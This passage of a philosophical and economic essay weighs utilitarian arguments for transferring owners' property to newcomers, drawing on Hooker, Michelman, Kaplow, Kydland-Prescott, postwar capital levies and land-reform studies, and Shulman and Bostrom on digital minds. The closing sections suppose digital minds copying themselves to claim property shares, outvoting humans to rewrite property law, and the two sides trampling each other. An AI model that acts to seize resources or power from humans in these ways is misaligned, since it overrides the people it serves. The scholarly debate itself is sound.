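Suppose a sixty-year-old farmer has always believed that her land is hers. The costs that Hooker and Fletcher describe are those of teaching children, which don't include her distress at having to unlearn the old rules. On the natural reading of the principle, that distress therefore plays no part in choosing the code. Yet the code determines what is right and wrong for her today, as well as for children who have yet to learn it. If it gives her land to newcomers, she would be acting wrongly by keeping it.

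Hooker's position is almost the reverse of Bentham's. Bentham counted the disappointment of living owners, which ends when they die, while Hooker counts the difficulty of raising unselfish children, which recurs in every generation. Hooker's approach therefore gives current owners no special protection, but it gives owners in every generation a reason to expect that they will not be morally required to give up everything they have.

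How much it may ask still depends on what newcomers would gain. Suppose a code requires people to give up a share g of what they own. Let the net gain from their doing so be b × g, and let the cost of teaching each generation to accept the rule be 50g², on the assumption that the last sacrifices are the hardest to teach. The best code raises g until a little more sacrifice would cost as much as it gains, which happens when

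b = 100g.

People should give up a tenth of what they own if b is 10, half if b is 50, and everything if b is 100 or more. Hooker and Fletcher say that the duty to do good for others ends once a person has made some significant total sacrifice over a lifetime, and that this limit also applies to the duty to prevent disasters. But they derive the limit from the burdens of teaching a more demanding rule, and those burdens do not rise just because the beneficiaries gain more. A limit that makes sense when people are helping one another might be much too low when they could help super-beneficiaries.

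Hooker and Fletcher also qualify the phrase "each new generation" to exclude future generations whose natures differ from ours because of genetic engineering or some other technological breakthrough. They cite Hooker's 2005 exchange with the philosopher Richard Arneson on this point. The exclusion is reasonable because, if engineers produced a generation of saints who could learn the most demanding code without effort, it would be unreasonable to bind ordinary people by that code. Newcomers who differ greatly from humans would presumably be excluded too, so nobody could argue that humans should give up their property because such newcomers would find it easy to give up theirs.

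However, the clause only concerns who has to learn the code, so it doesn't justify ignoring the newcomers' well-being. Even people who can't yet learn a rule can benefit from it, as babies do from the rule against killing.

Hooker has a good reply on behalf of the sixty-year-old farmer. The children who learn the code will later acquire homes, and circumstances may change again during their lives. If every improvement in the rules took effect overnight, they could never feel secure. A rule that protects people who relied on earlier rules, perhaps through notice or compensation, could therefore be worth teaching to every generation. Once in the code, this rule also protects the farmer, but only as much as it would be best to protect everyone in her position. As Bentham's case showed, the delay worth imposing gets shorter as the other side's gain increases.

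The reply must account for a period in which hardly anyone accepts the new rules. The philosopher Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that Hooker judges codes as if about 90 per cent of people had internalised them, so the chosen rules may work badly when far fewer have. Ridge proposed choosing the code with the best average results across all levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher answered that an average can be misleading. They imagined one code that scores 100 whether 1, 50 or 100 per cent of people accept it, and another that scores 323 at one of these levels and −10 at the other two. The second code has the higher average, 101, but does worse at two of the three levels.

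Hooker and Fletcher also argue that Hooker's code can adapt to low acceptance without special rules for each level, because it includes general duties to do good and to prevent disaster, and the duty to prevent disaster can override other rules. Suppose only 5 per cent of people accept a new law giving land to newcomers, and enforcing it at once would lead to riots and empty the shops. The duty to prevent disaster would then give officials a strong reason to wait. But they say that when every option is disastrous, the duty is to prevent the bigger disaster. If the newcomers would die without the land, officials may have to risk the riots.

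## When the law takes or devalues property: theory and record since 1945

For both Harsanyi and Hooker, whether newcomers may take existing holdings depends partly on how much harm a rule permitting this does to everyone who lives under it. Neither measured that harm. Since 1945, lawyers and economists have worked out in some detail what the harm consists of, and several governments have taken enough property to give some idea of how owners react.

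### Michelman's test

The United States Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes someone's property, but many people lose just as much from public decisions and receive nothing. Michelman (1967) collected odd examples in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*. A highway authority that widens a road over a foot or two of unused frontage will very likely have to pay the owner, but it may owe nothing to a shopkeeper whose business is ruined because the same works divert traffic.

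Michelman, a professor at Harvard Law School, looked to Bentham for a better principle. He thought that a utilitarian should value security only as "a shield for morale", so a government should pay for a loss when leaving it unpaid would do too much damage to morale. To make this exact, he defined three quantities, all measured in money:

- Efficiency gains (E) are what the people who benefit from a measure would pay to have it, minus what the losers would demand for agreeing to it.
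- Demoralization costs (D) are the distress that losers and their sympathisers feel because nobody has paid them, plus the production lost when they, or others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.
- Settlement costs (S) are the time, effort and resources needed to agree on compensation, including for everyone else whose claim looks much the same.

The compensation money itself is not on the list, because it passes from taxpayers to owners without being used up. A government that goes ahead must bear either D or S, and will do best to choose the smaller. It should therefore go ahead only if

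E > min(D, S),

and it should pay compensation if S is less than D.

Suppose a town wants to turn a quiet lane into a main road. Drivers would pay £10 million for it and the residents would want £7 million to agree, so E is £3 million. If ten households bear the whole loss, settling with them might cost £200,000 in surveyors' and lawyers' fees, while refusing to pay might cause £2 million of distress and lost construction across the town (D). The town should build the road and pay, for a net gain of £2.8 million. Now suppose that 40,000 households each lose £175 from extra noise. Assessing all their claims might cost £5 million, but few people will be very distressed by losing £175, so D might be only £1 million. The town should build the road and pay nobody. If D were £4 million, the town should not build the road, because the cost of either compensating the households or refusing to would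 exceed the £3 million gain.

People go on working and saving despite the risk of earthquakes, so it isn't obvious why D should ever be large. Michelman's explanation is that a majority, unlike an earthquake, acts on purpose. A majority that has taken from a minority once may look for ways to do so again, and its victims will stay anxious and spend their energy on defending themselves. He offered this as an assumption that a utilitarian defence of compensation needs, and did not claim to have evidence for it.

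On this account, people mind a burden less if they share in the benefits, as when a planning rule keeps factories out of a whole district, or if they had enough influence to get something in return. A rule that moved holdings from owners to newcomers would assign all the losses to one group and all the gains to another, the pattern most likely to frighten people. But owners who still controlled the legislature would have less reason to feel exploited.

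Officials could also reduce D by keeping quiet. Michelman imagines that conservation officials close a wilderness to travel, and the owner of a small hunting camp has to shut it because nobody can reach it. If the case demoralizes hardly anyone because few people hear about it, a utilitarian official might decide not to compensate the owner. Officials would not have this option if everyone knew the rule, as Harsanyi assumes.

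Michelman's test is hard to apply to newcomers for two reasons. He measures gains by what people would pay, so a newcomer with no money gains nothing by his measure, however much good the land would do it. We can measure everything in utility instead, but compensation can then itself reduce total utility. A newcomer who can grow nine times as much wheat on a field as its present owner can fully compensate the owner out of the harvest and still be far better off. A newcomer who grows the same amount of wheat but enjoys each loaf nine times as much would have to hand over the whole crop. Michelman remarked that it would be irrational to intervene and then pay compensation that defeated the purpose of intervening. His test therefore works much better for newcomers who produce more than existing owners than for those who only enjoy things more.

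### When compensation encourages waste

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) questioned whether governments should protect owners from changes in the law at all. He argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty. A firm that builds a factory for a product nobody wants bears the loss, which gives it a reason to study the market first. A firm that builds something the law may soon forbid should likewise bear the loss if the law changes, so that it has a reason to study politics before building.

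Compensation is one type of transition rule, a rule about how a change in the law treats what people did under the old law. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) considers rules ranging from full compensation, through exemptions for existing investments and delayed introduction, to immediate and even retroactive change. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, he concludes that compensation, exemptions and phase-ins are all inefficient because they shield people from some of the effects of their own actions. He concludes this even after allowing that people with private insurance may take less care.

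Suppose a building would cost 100 units and be worth 130, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the state will soon need the land for a road and knock the building down. Its expected value is 0.6 × 130 = 78, so nobody should build it. An owner who bears the risk won't build it, but one who expects full compensation will, because they will receive 130 whatever happens. Society then loses 22 units on average.

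The opposite follows if the state means to give the building to a newcomer instead of demolishing it. Somebody will then enjoy the building in either case, so it is well worth building if the newcomer values it at 130 or more. But an owner who expects no compensation still has only a 60 per cent chance of keeping it, so the owner values it at 78 and won't build. Society loses at least 30 units because the owner takes the risk into account.

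So Kaplow's objection is strong when a change in the law makes an investment useless, but weak when the investment stays useful to a new owner, as it would in most redistribution to newcomers. The same distinction helps in assessing Bentham's long notice periods. If owners know that a valley will become a reservoir in fifty years, it is good that they stop draining its fields, but if they know that newcomers will farm it, their failure to dig drains is a loss.

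The objection applies in full to assets that suit only their present owners. If owners could foresee the arrival of newcomers who had no use for human houses, a promise of full compensation would lead people to keep building houses that would soon be empty.

Kaplow also relies on people being able to insure themselves. Later writers in law and economics have accepted that the state may have to step in where insurance markets fail, for instance because mainly the people at greatest risk buy cover. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that replacing public compensation with private insurance would bring negligible efficiency gains at best. Probably no one could insure every existing owner against the same redistribution, since the insurer's own assets would be among those taken.

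Shavell (2008) gives a different reason for leaving some old arrangements in place. If people have already spent money to comply with the old rule, changing it may bring less benefit than if everyone were starting afresh. Suppose a new filter costs a factory 8 units and prevents 10 units of pollution damage. A new factory should install it. An old factory whose filter already prevents 7 of those units would spend 8 to prevent only 3 more, so the law should leave it alone. This reason for protecting what people have built does not depend on whether a change would disappoint them, but it does not apply when a newcomer would gain more than it costs to adapt what is there.

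### Why "only once" is hard to believe

If fear of future takings causes most of the harm, a government might try to take a great deal once and promise never to do it again. Economists call a one-off tax on wealth a capital levy. When the tax is based on what people owned on some past date, they can't reduce their bill by working or saving less now, so the levy seems to have no effect on incentives.

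The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained what is wrong with this reasoning in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government that wants only what is best for its citizens, and chooses the best policy at each moment given what has already happened, will generally do worse than one bound by a rule. People make decisions today partly by predicting what the government will do later. Once they have made those decisions, a government that looks only forward has no reason to consider how expectations of its policy affected them. The best policy to announce in advance is then no longer the best one to carry out, a problem known as time inconsistency.

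Patents are a familiar example. Once someone has invented a drug, it would do the most good to let every factory make it. But if governments always did so, few people would spend years looking for new drugs. Kydland and Prescott also describe a flood plain where nobody should live. People build there anyway because they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them with dams. The owners do something wasteful because they expect the state to rescue them, much as Kaplow feared.

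The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) applies the idea to capital in a simple model, related to one by Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*. A government has to raise a fixed sum from a tax on capital income at rate θ and a tax on wages at rate τ. The least harmful combination satisfies

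ε_K θ/(1 − θ) = ε_L τ/(1 − τ),

where ε_K and ε_L measure how strongly saving and work respond to what people get to keep. The more responsive something is, the less the government should tax it. Before people save, ε_K is positive. Afterwards it is zero, because the capital is already there, and the government should take all the income from capital before it touches wages.

For example, suppose that without taxes people would have 100 units of capital income and 1,000 of wages, that each falls in proportion to its own tax rate, and that the government needs 176 units. Saving and work then respond equally to taxes, so the best plan is to tax both at 20 per cent. Capital income falls to 80 units and wages to 800, and the taxes raise 16 + 160 = 176.

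Once people have saved, a government that wants only to help them can do better by breaking its word. It can take all 80 units of capital income and raise the other 96 with a wage tax of only 10.8 per cent. But if people foresee this, they save nothing, so there is no capital to tax and the wage tax has to rise to 22.8 per cent to bring in all 176.

Everyone in this model is alike, so the government gains nothing by moving wealth from one person to another. Its only reason to break its promise is to tax work a little less. If it could give the capital to newcomers who would benefit thousands of times more, it would be far more tempted to break the promise, and people would find the promise harder to believe. An act-utilitarian legislature would face this temptation whenever people had saved something worth taking, just as it would once owners had planted their trees.

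The argument protects only what people make or save, and not the land itself, which is roughly where Mill drew the line.

### What might make the promise credible

Economists have suggested several ways for governments to bind themselves. Kydland and Prescott favoured rules that take effect only some time after a legislature adopts them, which makes it harder to surprise people. Concern for its reputation may also lead a government to keep its promises. Many countries have handed control of interest rates to independent central banks. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, finds it hard to imagine an elected government giving up control of taxation in the same way.

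It may be easier to convince people that a levy depends on some rare event. In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, the economic historian Barry Eichengreen (1989) argues that saving need not fall after a levy if people fully anticipated the kind of event that would trigger it, outsiders can verify that the event has happened, and the government does not control it. A major war might meet these conditions. O'Donovan contrasts such a levy with one that Donald Trump proposed in the late 1990s to pay off the American national debt. Since governments can always run up more debt, taxpayers would have had good reason to expect another levy.

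Even a levy that meets all of Eichengreen's conditions does some harm before it is imposed. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that would lead to a 50 per cent levy, owners expect to lose half a per cent of their wealth a year on average. That would affect saving much as a small annual wealth tax does, but imposing the levy would not shake confidence further.

The arrival of newcomers does not fit these conditions well. It might count as a single event beyond the government's control if they come from outside and nobody can bring more of them. But if people create them, a government that permits this controls the event that justifies the levy, and there may be more newcomers next year. Bentham had this worry about dividing property afresh at every birth, and it is more serious than the general suspicion that politicians don't keep their promises.

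The record also gives some support to that suspicion. Italy imposed a capital levy after the First World War and another in 1937, while preparing for war again. Finland imposed levies in 1941 and 1945. O'Donovan reports that Iceland and Ireland both extended supposedly temporary wealth taxes after the 2008 financial crisis. But voters objected and both taxes expired soon afterwards, so elections may sometimes protect owners better than a government's promise that a tax will be temporary.

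### Capital levies after the two world wars

Eichengreen found that most capital levies failed mainly because resistance from property owners and debate in parliament caused delays, which gave people time to move their money abroad. Loss of faith in the government's word was a smaller factor. He concluded that levies succeed only in cases like Japan after the Second World War, where an occupying power could suppress part of the democratic process and took the blame. The International Monetary Fund (IMF 2013) relied on this history in a blog post warning that any such levy was likely to be very distorting.

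Czechoslovakia's levy after the First World War was a partial exception. According to Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, Eichengreen judged it marginally successful, partly because the government acted quickly, controlled capital movements and set the money aside for the costs of founding a new state. The levy also fell largely on a small German minority. That may have made it easier to pass, but it is also the sort of majority exploitation that Michelman thought would alarm people most. O'Donovan notes that the levy raised only about half of what the government expected.

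O'Donovan's main criticism is that Eichengreen looked at only one post-1945 levy. Most of the others worked much better than those of the 1920s. Governments combined them with currency reforms and capital controls, and most taxed wealth as it had stood on a past date. The following figures from O'Donovan and Brassac show how much the levies varied.

| Country | Rate on wealth | Time to pay | Size relative to one year's national income |
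|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 5% | 7 years | 21% collected |
| Netherlands | 4–20% | 2 years | roughly 15%, including a tax on wartime gains |
| France | 3–20% | 4 years | 12% assessed, 3–4% collected after inflation, including a tax on wartime gains |
| West Germany | 50% | 30 years | about 60% assessed |

The West German levy is the closest of these to a transfer from existing owners to newcomers. Some eight million Germans expelled from the east had arrived with almost nothing, and bombing had destroyed many other people's homes. Those who had kept their property had usually done so by luck. A 1952 law charged them half the value of what they had owned on 21 June 1948, just after the currency reform, and the proceeds went to help those who had lost everything.

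An owner with 100,000 marks on that date owed 50,000, or about 1,700 a year before interest, and could usually pay it out of income. Anything the owner built or saved after June 1948 was exempt. The levy therefore took a large share of existing wealth but left people good reasons to create more, almost the reverse of Mill's plan. Brassac finds that the levy raised about 2.2 per cent of national income a year in the 1950s. It also won considerable public support after years of parliamentary debate, contrary to Eichengreen's view that democratic debate dooms a levy.

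West Germany grew very fast in those years, which makes it hard to believe that a large taking must destroy people's willingness to invest. The levy may still have done harm, since nobody knows how fast the country would have grown without it. It was also clearly a response to the war, so owners could reasonably think they would not have to pay again unless Germany lost another one.

Brassac's study of the French levy provides the most recent detailed evidence on how owners respond. The Resistance promised a levy in March 1944, and the government enacted it in August 1945 on wealth held that June. About 2.4 million households filed returns, declaring roughly 85 per cent of all private wealth. Economists at the time saw no large sales of assets and no sizeable effect on saving, credit or production.

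This is reassuring about small levies but is weak evidence about large ones. After deductions, the levy on wealth came to only 3.7 per cent of what people declared, and they could pay in instalments. Brassac's sample of about 2,300 Parisian returns shows that it worked more like an extra income tax than a confiscation. France also taxed wartime gains at nominal rates of up to 100 per cent, but in practice it assessed about 9 per cent of declared gains, and many profiteers escaped. Capital controls limited what owners could do with their money in 1945. Owners today can move money abroad much more easily, so we should not expect them to respond as calmly to a levy announced a year in advance.

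### Japan's land reform

Japan took both money and land. Its capital levy of 1946–47 fell mainly on the richest 2 or 3 per cent of families and raised over 10 per cent of national income in a year, according to O'Donovan. To discourage owners from undervaluing their property, the government could buy anything at the price its owner had declared.

The land reform began in the same period, under pressure from the American occupation authorities. In 1945 tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's agricultural land and often paid about half the crop in rent. The state bought all the tenanted land of absentee landlords. Resident landlords could keep about one hectare of tenanted land in most of the country, and more in Hokkaido. By 1950 the state had transferred about a third of all farmland, or some 80 per cent of the tenanted land, to the people who farmed it, and only about a tenth of farmland still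 had tenants.

The state compensated the landlords, but it fixed the price in yen at the start and paid largely in long-term bonds, which then lost most of their value to inflation. Although the state had legally bought the land, in practice it had taken most of it for very little. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the price was just. Former landlords' sense of loss clearly lasted a long time, since they went on campaigning and parliament voted them a further payment in 1965.

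Harvests recovered and rural poverty fell. It is hard to know how much the reform contributed to the harvests, because farmers also got better seed, more fertiliser and guaranteed rice prices. Farm sizes hardly changed, since the reform mostly gave farmers the fields they already worked. They now owned their land securely, and the state did not keep redividing it as their families grew.

Japan later had one of the highest saving rates in the world, which would be very surprising if one large taking were enough to stop people saving for the future. But Eichengreen's explanation of the levy also applies to the land reform. Foreign occupiers had backed the reform and handed power back in 1952, so savers had little reason to expect their own government to repeat it. The beneficiaries were also neighbours with the same needs as the landlords, and only a limited number of tenants could claim land.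 Neither fact would reassure owners facing an open-ended supply of newcomers.

### How much security matters to investment

We cannot use national histories to separate the effects of insecure property from those of everything else that happens after a war. Two studies come closer to isolating these effects by comparing people in the same place with more and less secure land.

In *The Profits of Power*, Goldstein and Udry (2008) studied farmers in Akwapim, in southern Ghana. Many grow maize and cassava, and they restore the soil by leaving plots fallow for several years. Extended families that trace descent through women control much of the land, and their leaders assign plots partly according to need and partly according to influence. A farmer who leaves a plot fallow may lose it to a relative who wants to plant it. Farmers who hold local office are much less likely to lose land this way.

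Officeholders left their land fallow for longer and harvested substantially more from it. Because they might simply have been better farmers, Goldstein and Udry also compared plots farmed by the same person, and found that people invested more in the plots where their rights were more secure. This is good evidence of an incentive effect, and it comes from a system quite like the one a utilitarian might recommend, in which land that someone is not using may go to someone who needs it more. Such a system can help a family feed a relative this year but still leave it with poorer soil because farmers fallow less.

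Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, studied a suburb of Buenos Aires that squatters had occupied in 1981. A 1984 law expropriated the land, with compensation for its legal owners, to give it to the squatters. Some owners accepted the money, and the families on their land received titles. Other owners contested the amount in the slow Argentine courts, which left the families on their land without titles for many years. The two groups of families were otherwise much alike, because the squatters had no say in the owners' decisions and the plots lay next to each other.

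Families with titles improved their homes and scored about 37 per cent higher on an overall index of housing quality than families without them. They also had smaller households, and their children stayed in school longer. They did not earn noticeably more, and easier borrowing does not explain the results. Apparently people who expected to keep their houses were more willing to spend their own money and effort on them.

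This result supports secure property in general, but it offers less support for protecting existing owners. The families who built better houses were the newcomers, and they could do so because the state had taken the land from its previous owners. Galiani and Schargrodsky did not study whether landowners elsewhere in Argentina became more cautious, which is the harm that would matter most to Bentham and Harsanyi. Neither study measures the distress that insecurity causes, apart from its effect on what people build or grow.

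Even so, the figure from Buenos Aires gives a sense of scale. If secure families have 37 per cent more housing, insecure ones have about 27 per cent less than they could have. Suppose, very roughly, that a rule allowing newcomers to take half of everything reduced production by the same 27 per cent. Owners would be left with about 0.365 units for every unit they now enjoy, and newcomers would get the other 0.365. If each unit of resources always adds the same amount of well-being, and we leave distress aside, the rule does more good than harm when

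0.365 + 0.365k > 1,

that is, when newcomers benefit more than about 1.7 times as much as owners. If they benefited nine times as much, production would have to fall by 80 per cent before the rule did more harm than good. At 9,999 times as much, it would have to fall by 99.98 per cent. Nothing in the record from Germany, Japan, Ghana or Argentina comes near that. In the model of the capital levy, saving does stop completely, but only because the government takes everything and everyone sees it coming.

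## Shulman and Bostrom on digital minds and human property, 2020 to 2022

Lost production is a weak reason to protect an owner's property from a newcomer who would benefit from it thousands of times more, so it matters a great deal whether such a newcomer is possible. Shulman and Bostrom, of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that digital minds could be such newcomers. They listed nine ways digital minds might get more well-being than humans from the same resources.

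### How a digital mind could gain so much

Because digital minds are software, anyone with spare hardware could copy a mature one almost at once, whereas a human takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up. A thousand digital minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber humanity in about two years. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people may keep making copies until a copy earns only what it costs to run, which might be too little to keep a human alive.

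A digital mind may also be cheap to keep, because it needs no house, food or medicine, and virtual goods generally cost less than physical ones. Low running costs and large numbers matter on almost any theory of well-being, because a mind has to be running before it can enjoy, want or achieve anything. But David Mathers (2022) points out in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for low running costs beyond the falling price of computer hardware.

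Mathers also accuses them of confusing individuals with groups. A super-beneficiary is by definition a single, unusually efficient being, yet the first path on their list is fast copying. A billion copies could each need as many resources as a human to be equally well off, and produce more total well-being only because there were more of them. Shulman and Bostrom evidently knew the difference, since their abstract separates the collective benefits of mass-produced minds from the stronger claims of individual ones, but they blur it in their list.

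The difference matters to owners because somebody decides how many copies to make. Suppose the law gives every existing mind an equal share of property, so that one human and one digital mind hold half each. If the digital mind makes 99 copies of itself, it and its copies will hold 99 per cent. Anyone who knows this rule has a reason to make copies just to claim more, and Harsanyi would count that incentive against the rule. He would have no such objection to a single newcomer who gained more from each unit of property.

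Speed is the third path. Computer circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so speed doesn't make each year of experience cheaper, but it does let one mind make use of more resources. A digital mind can buy something very like a second year of life within the same year, which even a rich human can't do. Its gains therefore stay nearly proportional to its resources until it approaches the limits of the technology.

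Suppose, then, that the owner's utility is still logarithmic but the newcomer gains c units from every unit of resources, however many it already has. If the owner holds an amount h, total utility is greatest when 1/h = c, and so

h = 1/c.

This is a fixed amount rather than a fixed share, so if the world became a thousand times richer, a utilitarian would give all the extra wealth to the newcomer.

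All this assumes that a thousand years of thought packed into one calendar year count as a thousand years of life. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, doubts that time counts for more just because it feels longer. Drivers who have been in a crash report that time seemed to slow down, and on one theory this happens because our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. Mogensen argues that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster relative to those events.

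In the usual argument for the other side, scientists record a woman named Simone's brain activity throughout her life and later replay it on computers, once in less than an hour and once over decades. Both replays feel the same from the inside, so many people conclude that they contain equal well-being. Mogensen replies that we could also match every moment of a uniform one-second pain with a moment of a two-second pain that feels exactly like it, yet the longer pain is surely worse. In an online discussion of Mogensen's paper, one reader suggested avoiding disputed theories of computation by comparing two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. The disagreement is mainly about pleasures and pains, since the number of discoveries a mind makes in a year doesn't depend on how long the year felt.

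Other paths depend on pleasure. Humans tire of most pleasures because evolution shaped those pleasures to serve reproduction, and Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could spare digital minds this boredom. More speculatively, they suggest that digital minds could feel pleasures beyond any that humans know. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal does nearly as much good. A designer could make a digital mind's best pleasures as strong as our worst pains.

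Mathers is sceptical, and leans towards comparing minds on a scale where everyone's greatest pleasure is equally intense. A commenter objected that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, so no scale could equate both their greatest pleasures and their worst pains. Mathers accepted that this probably defeats the simple version of the idea. Superhuman pleasure may therefore be possible, but the objection doesn't provide a way to measure it.

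Harsanyi's theory of well-being counts informed preferences, and designers could give a digital mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers exclude preferences they consider unreasonable, but Harsanyi excluded only ill-informed and antisocial ones, so his theory would count this wish. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) reports that philosophers still dispute whether strong desires would be enough for strong welfare claims in a mind with few conscious experiences. Even if they are, this mind would pose little threat to property owners, because its wish is already satisfied and it would gain nothing from a farm except the electricity to keep running.

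The remaining paths are stronger preferences, greater quantities of goods such as knowledge and friendship, and a more efficient size of mind. It would be a coincidence if brains of exactly human size were the best at producing well-being. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, many tiny minds would produce the most well-being, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would.

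Shulman and Bostrom rely on the number of paths more than on any one of them. If each of the nine had an independent one in five chance of working, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one worked. The chances are not independent, though, because all nine fail if software can't have well-being.

### Why rejecting utilitarianism doesn't settle the matter

Shulman and Bostrom think a simple utilitarian who assumes perfect compliance would straightforwardly conclude that humans ought to transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them.

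The assumption of perfect compliance removes most of Harsanyi's concerns. If people would plough, save and build just as much after learning that they would keep nothing, the transfer would not damage incentives. Harsanyi's case for property rights concerns people who care more about themselves and their families than about strangers. Shulman and Bostrom do not discuss this argument, and cite him only for his theorem about adding up utilities.

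Many people who reject utilitarianism think giving away one's own property is generous but not required, and taking someone else's is wrong. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds would still threaten human interests under principles these people accept, including equal treatment in welfare payments, political equality and the freedom to have children.

They give the example of a basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as a remedy if AI puts humans out of work. Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each of them £20,000 a year, just enough to live on, for a total of £200 billion. Then 990 million digital minds arrive, each able to live on £200 a year. If the same budget is divided equally, everyone will receive £200, which keeps a digital mind running for a year and a human alive for less than four days. If the government instead tries to keep as many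 minds alive as possible, it will support all the digital minds first, and the remaining £2 billion will support only one human in a hundred.

Mathers replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs everyone else, so a government could pay humans more because they need more. In the example, meeting everyone's needs would cost £398 billion, which the country might be able to afford. But each additional billion digital minds would add £200 billion to the cost. Paying according to need therefore protects humans only if somebody limits copying or the copies pay enough tax to cover their own support.

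Democracy creates a similar difficulty, because if every mind has a vote, a large digital majority could rewrite the tax system and property law by ordinary legislation. Humans might claim a special privilege by arguing that they are more powerful or that communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. They add that a digital mind working in our offices and factories may be a closer member of our community than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

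### Three ways to divide the world

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They judge that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B for a total utilitarian, and may be at least 90 per cent as good as A for an ordinary human. They use the 0.01 per cent as an illustration without deriving it, although the logarithmic division gives humans the same share when a newcomer benefits 9,999 times as much.

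If policies A and B are equally likely, each side can expect about half of the best possible outcome by its own standard. Policy C would guarantee humans 90 per cent and the other side 99.99 per cent, so both should prefer it. But humans who care only about themselves should refuse C if they are more than 90 per cent sure of getting A. Many may feel that sure, because humans own everything before any digital minds exist.

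The 90 per cent figure depends on enormous future wealth. The economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold for 0.01 per cent of it to equal everything humans have now. Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they get from great wealth to 90 per cent, and supposes they are relying on diminishing marginal utility.

How much wealth they need depends on how quickly the marginal utility of wealth diminishes. Let w be a human's wealth as a multiple of bare subsistence, and let well-being be ln w. Dividing wealth by 10,000 always subtracts about 9.2 units of well-being. For that loss to be only a tenth of the total, the human must start with about 92 units, which requires about 10⁴⁰ times subsistence wealth. If well-being is instead 1 − 1/w, which levels off, 100,000 times subsistence is enough. So the claim is plausible if there is a limit to how good wealth can make a human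 life, and very demanding otherwise. Mathers notes that Bostrom had suggested in an earlier article that humans might discover new and expensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being.

Policy C also has a large drawback for a utilitarian, even though it gives digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources. In a future that could support a quadrillion digital minds, the resources reserved for humans could support 100 billion of them. A utilitarian who was certain of utilitarianism and free to choose would still pick B. Shulman and Bostrom recommend making C more likely because we may be wrong about morality, because people hold many different moral views, and because a compromise may prevent a fight.

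### Keeping the bargain

They think it is easier to describe such a future than to stop either side from trampling on the other once both exist. This is a form of time inconsistency with far more at stake than a capital levy. An arrangement that looked attractive beforehand must then survive in practice, and enforcing it must still be morally permissible.

For the practical problem, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. Each generation would have to pass on this commitment very reliably. If each had a 99 per cent chance of doing so, the commitment would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred generations, and digital generations could be short.

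Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise a further concern in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims that they had circulated as a draft in 2022. If wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at their historical rate but on a digital timescale, humans will live through far more of them. A country that used to suffer one upheaval a century would suffer one about every five weeks if events moved a thousand times faster. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security will require extremely stable institutions, and they suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. The less capable side might design the bot and the more capable side inspect it, so that the less capable side need not fear a hidden trick. However, the less capable side may be unable to design a good enough bot.

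Zack M. Davis, in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, thinks that the case for compromise does not depend on super-beneficiaries, because an AI that cared only about making paperclips would also be almost fully satisfied with 99.99 per cent of the universe. But Davis says we lack a way to "actually, knowably make that deal". A co-author of the *Propositions* replied that the list was what remained of an abandoned book project, and defended it as a rough set of ideas that might be useful in many different futures. That is a fair defence, but owners would still need some way to hold the other side to the bargain.

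Shulman and Bostrom propose judging an arrangement for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it among humans in similar circumstances. They hold that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Some special rules for digital minds would still not be prejudice, because humans in similar circumstances might face similar limits. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by making parents put up money for each child's needs in advance. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their duplicates.

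Shulman and Bostrom think preserving human property could be defensible as a practical compromise, even if the best moral theory would not recommend it. They compare humans to minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Most people think it is acceptable to protect these groups even though the money could do more good elsewhere.

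The comparison is a stronger argument for looking after humans than for protecting their property rights. Receiving care does not give a disabled person ownership of a large part of the economy, and the majority that pays for the care can vote to reduce it. The comparison also relies on a conviction that simple utilitarians have trouble explaining, since in Sen's example they would give a disabled person less income than a pleasure-wizard.

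Shulman and Bostrom's defence rests on moral uncertainty and on avoiding conflict, whereas Harsanyi's argument about expectations depends on neither. The insecurity and lost investment that worried him would be harmful even if everyone were certain that utilitarianism is true and nobody could resist.

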